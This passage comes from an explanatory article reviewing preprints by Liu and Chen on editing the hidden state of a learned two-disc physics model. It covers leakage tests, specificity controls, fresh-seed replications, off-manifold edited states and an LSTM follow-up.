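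|**v**|²τ² + 2(**r**·**v**)τ + |**r**|² − 0.25 = 0

because their centres are then 0.5 apart. Solving this requires products of positions and velocities and a square root, along with some way to handle discs that miss each other. A weighted sum provides none of these.

The argument is weaker when nothing collides. The rollout lasts 3 time units, so an unobstructed disc ends at its current position plus three times its velocity. The map could encode this exactly, because it is a weighted sum of the permitted inputs. The map's small size doesn't protect against leakage either, since a map with 52 parameters would leak as surely as a large network if one of its 12 inputs came from the counterfactual run.

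### Five ways to start the rollout

The study compares five routes. They all use the same trained model and run for the same 12 steps, but start from different states at the anchor:

| Route | State at the anchor | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | The factual state | The model can predict the original course |
| Native counterfactual | The state after the model reads the changed velocity | The model can predict the changed course |
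| Full difference | The factual state plus the whole difference | The code inserts edits correctly |
| Privileged edit | The factual state plus the part of the difference along the four directions | Those directions can carry the change |
| Addressable edit | The factual state plus the output of the 52-parameter map | A researcher can compute a working edit from a request |

The edit results are hard to interpret unless the model succeeds on the native counterfactual route. If the model cannot predict the changed course even after reading the changed velocity, a failed edit does not show that the edit was at fault. Liu and Chen score this route against the simulator, so a model cannot pass just by being consistent with its own predictions. In the models they used for the final test, at least 92.2% of cases passed on the factual and native counterfactual routes.

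### Choosing four directions

A case must stay within five error limits to pass. Two cover the requested velocity at the anchor and the 12 later states. The other three cover derived quantities at the anchor (such as the distance between the discs), the numbers that the request should not change, and the physical consistency of the motion. A group passes if at least 80% of its cases pass and the median errors, run records and controls also meet their requirements.

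Liu and Chen score two groups separately. In the no-contact group, neither the factual nor the counterfactual run contains a collision during the rollout. In the contact group, the factual run contains one and the edit changes the later trajectory by at least 0.0001 in some coordinate. The smallest requested edit is 660 times that threshold, so the threshold excludes almost nothing. Chen and Liu later describe the contact group as cases in which the edit changes the contact itself, but the original definition also allows cases in which the discs collide at nearly the same time in both runs.

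The two-object study tried 1, 2, 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 32 directions in three development models and chose four, the smallest number with which at least two models passed both groups. The privileged edits gave the same result, so one or two directions were too few even when the procedure could read the right position along them.

Four directions might be enough because a request can change any of four velocity components. If each component shifted the hidden state along its own fixed line, four directions would capture every shift. However, Liu and Chen attach no physical meaning to the individual directions, and they did not test three directions. They also reject the idea that the hidden state itself is four-dimensional.

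### Three fresh models

Choosing the number of directions by its results could have favoured the development models. Liu and Chen therefore froze the procedure and trained three new models with different random seeds. Each new model got its own basis and its own map, fitted on 1,024 cases, and faced 256 test cases in each group. These are the shares of cases that passed with the addressable edit:

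| Fresh model | No contact | Contact | Both groups passed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.867 | 0.914 | Yes |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.922 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.711 | 0.973 | No |

Liu and Chen required two of the three models to pass, and two did. The third got 182 of its 256 no-contact cases right but needed 205. It did better with collisions, where the error limit is looser. For the 12 later states, the limit is 0.551 in the contact group and 0.287 in the no-contact group, in units scaled to the normal spread of each coordinate.

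Even the stricter limits are loose for small requests. In the no-contact group, the decoded velocity at the anchor may be wrong by 0.14 to 0.16 simulator units, depending on the disc and axis, but the two smaller requests change it by only 0.066 and 0.132. A run with no edit and otherwise perfect predictions would therefore stay within this limit for both requests and, by the same arithmetic, within the other four limits. For the 12 later states, its error would be at most about 0.20. Only the largest request clearly separates edited from unedited runs, because an unedited run's error would then be 0.34 to 0.40.

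If the three sizes were equally common, a perfect unedited run would therefore pass about two-thirds of the no-contact cases. Coverages of 0.867 and 0.711 should be compared with that baseline, which the third model barely exceeds. The 80% requirement would still reject such a run, and the test can reject inadequate edits, since those using one or two directions failed. Results for the largest requests alone would be much more informative than the pooled shares.

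Results from three models are also weak evidence of how often the procedure works. Chen and Liu later ran a related test, which begins with the same kind of addressable edit, on ten other models. Seven passed, a pass rate of 70% with a 95% confidence interval of 40% to 89%. One of the other three failed before the test began because its native counterfactual rollouts were too inaccurate.

### Requests that change two velocity components

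A harder test requires changing both the horizontal and vertical velocity of one disc. Liu and Chen reused the directions and the map they had fitted on single changes. With the discs' positions fixed, the map's output for a double request is the sum of its outputs for the two single requests, minus its output for a request of zero. This follows from the map's form, but the model may still respond incorrectly to the sum.

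They compared three routes on the same 101 test cases in each model. The table gives the median share of cases that passed, across three models for each kind of training:

| Counterfactuals in the model's training | Native | Privileged | Addressable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single changes only | 0.970 | 0.941 | 0.901 |
| Single and double changes | 0.990 | 1.000 | 0.980 |

The gap between the privileged and addressable edits is four cases out of 101 in the first row and two in the second. This comparison alone cannot distinguish a good map from a leaking one, because both could produce a small gap. The most natural reading is that little is lost when the procedure works from the request instead of the native counterfactual state, but the gap would also be small if the addressable procedure had access to that state.

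A procedure that copied the privileged coefficients would produce identical edits, but the two edits were well apart (distances of 0.631 and 0.770, on a scale where 2 means opposite edits). The addressable edits therefore reached similar pass rates from different starting states. These distances rule out wholesale copying, but not a weaker dependence on withheld data.

Pass rates also hide differences in accuracy. In models trained on double changes, the native route had a median error of 0.050 at the last step, measured on a larger set of cases, while the addressable edit's rollout error was 0.125. In models trained only on single changes, these errors were 0.130 and 0.157. Training on double changes improved the native rollouts far more than the edited ones, even though the addressable edit's pass rate rose to 0.980.

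### What the other controls exclude

An edit can be free of leakage and still succeed for an uninteresting reason. The specificity controls replace the intended edit with something that should not work:

| Control | What the researchers do | Explanation it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | Leave the factual state as it is | The two courses are too similar to tell apart |
| Sham edit | Send a request of zero through the map | The map has an effect even without a request |
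| Random edit | Add a random vector of the same length | Any disturbance of that size would work |
| Wrong object | Apply the edit for the other disc | The edit changes motion in general |
| Wrong time | Apply the edit at another step | The timing makes no difference |
| Wrong vector (double changes only) | Keep the disc and the size of the change, but alter its direction | Only the size of the change matters |

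The sham edit is a nontrivial control. The map includes constants and the discs' current state, so a request of zero can still produce a non-zero edit, which should leave the rollout unchanged.

In the three fresh models, all the controls for single changes behaved as required, and the random edit never reached the target. The random edit is a fairly weak control, though, because a random vector in 192 dimensions has on average only about 2% of its squared length along any given four directions, so most of it lies outside the part of the state that the intended edit uses. Chen and Liu later added a tougher version that stays within the four directions but is at right angles to the correct edit, and they also tested the correct edit with its sign reversed. Two of their nine usable models failed requirements that included these comparisons, although edits still spread through the hidden state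 in those two much as in the others.

The wrong-time control needs a sensitive measure. If the largest velocity change comes one step late, the disc ends up only 0.066 units from where it should be, about an eighth of its diameter. This error would barely affect a score over the later trajectory, but it would show in the velocity at the intended anchor. Liu and Chen report that the control behaved as required but give no figures.

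The map can also work at steps other than 7. A separate test applied the directions and map from step 7 unchanged at steps 5, 6, 8 and 9, with the requested change moved to the same step. Two of the three fresh models passed at all four steps. Refitting at each step gave the same count.

None of these specificity controls can detect leakage. Suppose the procedure copied the test case's entire native counterfactual state. The resulting edit would outperform no edit and a random vector, and it would differ from the edits for the wrong disc or the wrong time. It would pass every control because the controls measure the edit's effect, and a leaked edit has the correct effect.

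### An edit that did no better than nothing

Liu and Chen found the opposite failure when they tried to edit position. At step 7, they requested a shift of 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20 in one coordinate of one disc and left all velocities unchanged. The intended edit passed the raw rollout score in all three development models at every size, but so did a random edit of equal length and no edit at all.

The likely reason is that a position shift, unlike the effect of a velocity change, does not grow. Without a collision, a disc that starts 0.20 units to the right stays that far to the right. If Liu and Chen used the same limits as for velocity, ignoring the largest shift would give an error of 0.10 to 0.13 over the later states, well below the no-contact limit of 0.287.

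The position edit failed the wrong-object control in all three models at every size, because an edit aimed at the other disc did about as well. (The paper says that the criterion "fail[s] in 0/3 checkpoints", which reads as if all three passed, but its abstract and discussion make clear that none did.) Liu and Chen conclude that this edit does not qualify, but leave open whether a better position edit exists.

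A leakage test could not have found this. A procedure that always returns an edit of zero never uses the counterfactual run, so changing the withheld data does not change its output. In the position trial, that procedure would have passed both the leakage test and the raw score.

### States that the model does not normally reach

Even a specific edit without leakage can push the hidden state outside the region that the model reaches through ordinary processing. The model may then respond in ways unrelated to how it normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* studies this problem.

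Its simplest example is a circle of radius 1 that contains all the natural states, including (1, 0) and (0, 1). If a researcher combines the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1), the result is (1, 1), which is not a natural state because it lies outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre.

The study then tested three common methods: adding an average difference, rebuilding states with a sparse autoencoder (a network that expresses a state through a small number of learned features), and swapping components with Boundless DAS. In each case, the edited states lay further from the natural ones than two samples of natural states lay from each other. This need not matter, because the unusual part of the state may have no effect on later layers, or the edited state may stay in a region where the model's answer would be the same.

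A small constructed network shows how an edit can produce the intended answer while bypassing the normal mechanism. The network answers "A" if any of three units is active. Natural A inputs activate the first or second unit, B inputs activate none, and no natural input activates the third. Adding the average difference between A and B to one of the B inputs changes the answer to "A", but only because it activates the third unit. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the edit had triggered the normal mechanism for A.

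Such an effect can also stay hidden under some conditions. In an extended version of the network, the edited input still gives "A" when a separate context value is low, but gives a third answer, "C", when that value exceeds 0.75. Without an edit, the network gives "C" only when the context value exceeds 1.25. Tests that use only low context values would miss the side effect.

This creates a tension with leakage tests. Copying the whole native counterfactual state always puts the model in a state it reaches naturally, but the edit is fully privileged. An addressable edit satisfies the information rule but can produce an unnatural combination of values. In the disc world, the addressable edit changes the state along four directions and leaves the other 188 at their factual values, whereas the native counterfactual state may differ from the factual state along all of them.

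Liu and Chen do not report how far their edited states lie from natural ones. Their checks on physical consistency and on the unedited coordinates would catch some bad effects, but a hidden route can still produce a plausible trajectory. Chen and Liu provide indirect evidence by calculating which directions in the hidden state most affect the next eight predictions and comparing these directions between states. On a scale where 1 means complete overlap, the edit increased the overlap with the native counterfactual state by 0.08 to 0.10 in two models, but by only about 0.005 in a third. After the edit, the state in those first two models therefore responds to small disturbances somewhat more like the native counterfactual state.

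A possible remedy is to penalise unusual edited states during fitting. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* averages natural states that already have the intended values and penalises each edited state's distance from that average. With a small penalty, Boundless DAS produced less unusual states at the same accuracy. In a synthetic task, fitting with a version of this penalty alone reduced the distance between edited and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007. For an addressable edit, the averaged states would have to come from the fitting cases, because using the test case's own native counterfactual state would introduce a leak. The study offers no reliable way to tell harmful departures from natural states from harmless ones.

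### A follow-up that uses a privileged edit openly

In September 2026, a month after the first paper, Chen and Liu published a follow-up on how an edit spreads through the hidden state. In the original design, the edit leaves the four directions almost at once. On the fitting cases, only 0.8% to 13.7% of the change's squared length remains there after one step.

However, the change spreads in largely predictable directions. For each step, Chen and Liu calculate how the model would carry forward a very small disturbance of the factual state. They chain these calculations to predict where the original four directions will move. On held-out cases, the predicted directions contained 91% to 99% of the actual change.

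To test whether this also happens in another architecture, they trained a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a standard recurrent design that keeps two lists of numbers. It has about as many parameters as the first model and a state of 384 numbers. In development, edits along one, two or four directions did not start the counterfactual course, but edits along six did. For this network they used a privileged edit along six directions and did not build a map from requests to edits.

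Chen and Liu label this edit "privileged" throughout, and a privileged edit is acceptable for their question. After the anchor, they use only the factual run and the starting edit to predict where the change will go. No later counterfactual state enters the calculation, so the prediction could easily fail.

Their score also takes the privileged start into account. They add the predicted change to the factual state at a later step, let the model continue, and compute

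recovery = (factual error − restart error) / (factual error − edited error)

where every error is the distance from the native counterfactual rollout. If the error is 0.50 without an edit, 0.10 with the original edit and 0.14 after the restart, recovery is 0.36/0.40 = 0.9. The privileged edit's own success sets the denominator, so a good starting edit does not raise the score automatically.

In three fresh LSTMs, median recovery ranged from 0.894 to 0.986, and the moved directions contained 94% to 99.7% of the change. Chen and Liu claim that compact changes travel through both architectures in a similar way, but not that anyone can compute the LSTM edit from a request. The evidence for addressable edits therefore still comes from a single architecture.

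### How far the results extend

The disc world is far simpler than most settings in which people want to edit a model. Its motion is deterministic, it has no actions, and the model receives positions and velocities instead of images. In a video model, a researcher would first have to find a physical state and a request to use in place of the 12 permitted numbers. Liu and Chen make no claim about video, random environments or larger scenes.

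The fresh models are also only a partly independent replication. They share the original architecture, training data and procedure, and differ only in their random seeds. If the result holds across them, it is less likely to be an accident of one training run, but it could still come from a mistake in the shared data or evaluation code.

Both papers are preprints by the same two authors at Fudan University in Shanghai, so the follow-up extends the first study but is not an independent check on it. Chen and Liu link to their code and data, which gives other groups a starting point. A useful first experiment would be to deliberately pass the privileged coefficients to the addressable map and see whether the leakage test detects the leak.
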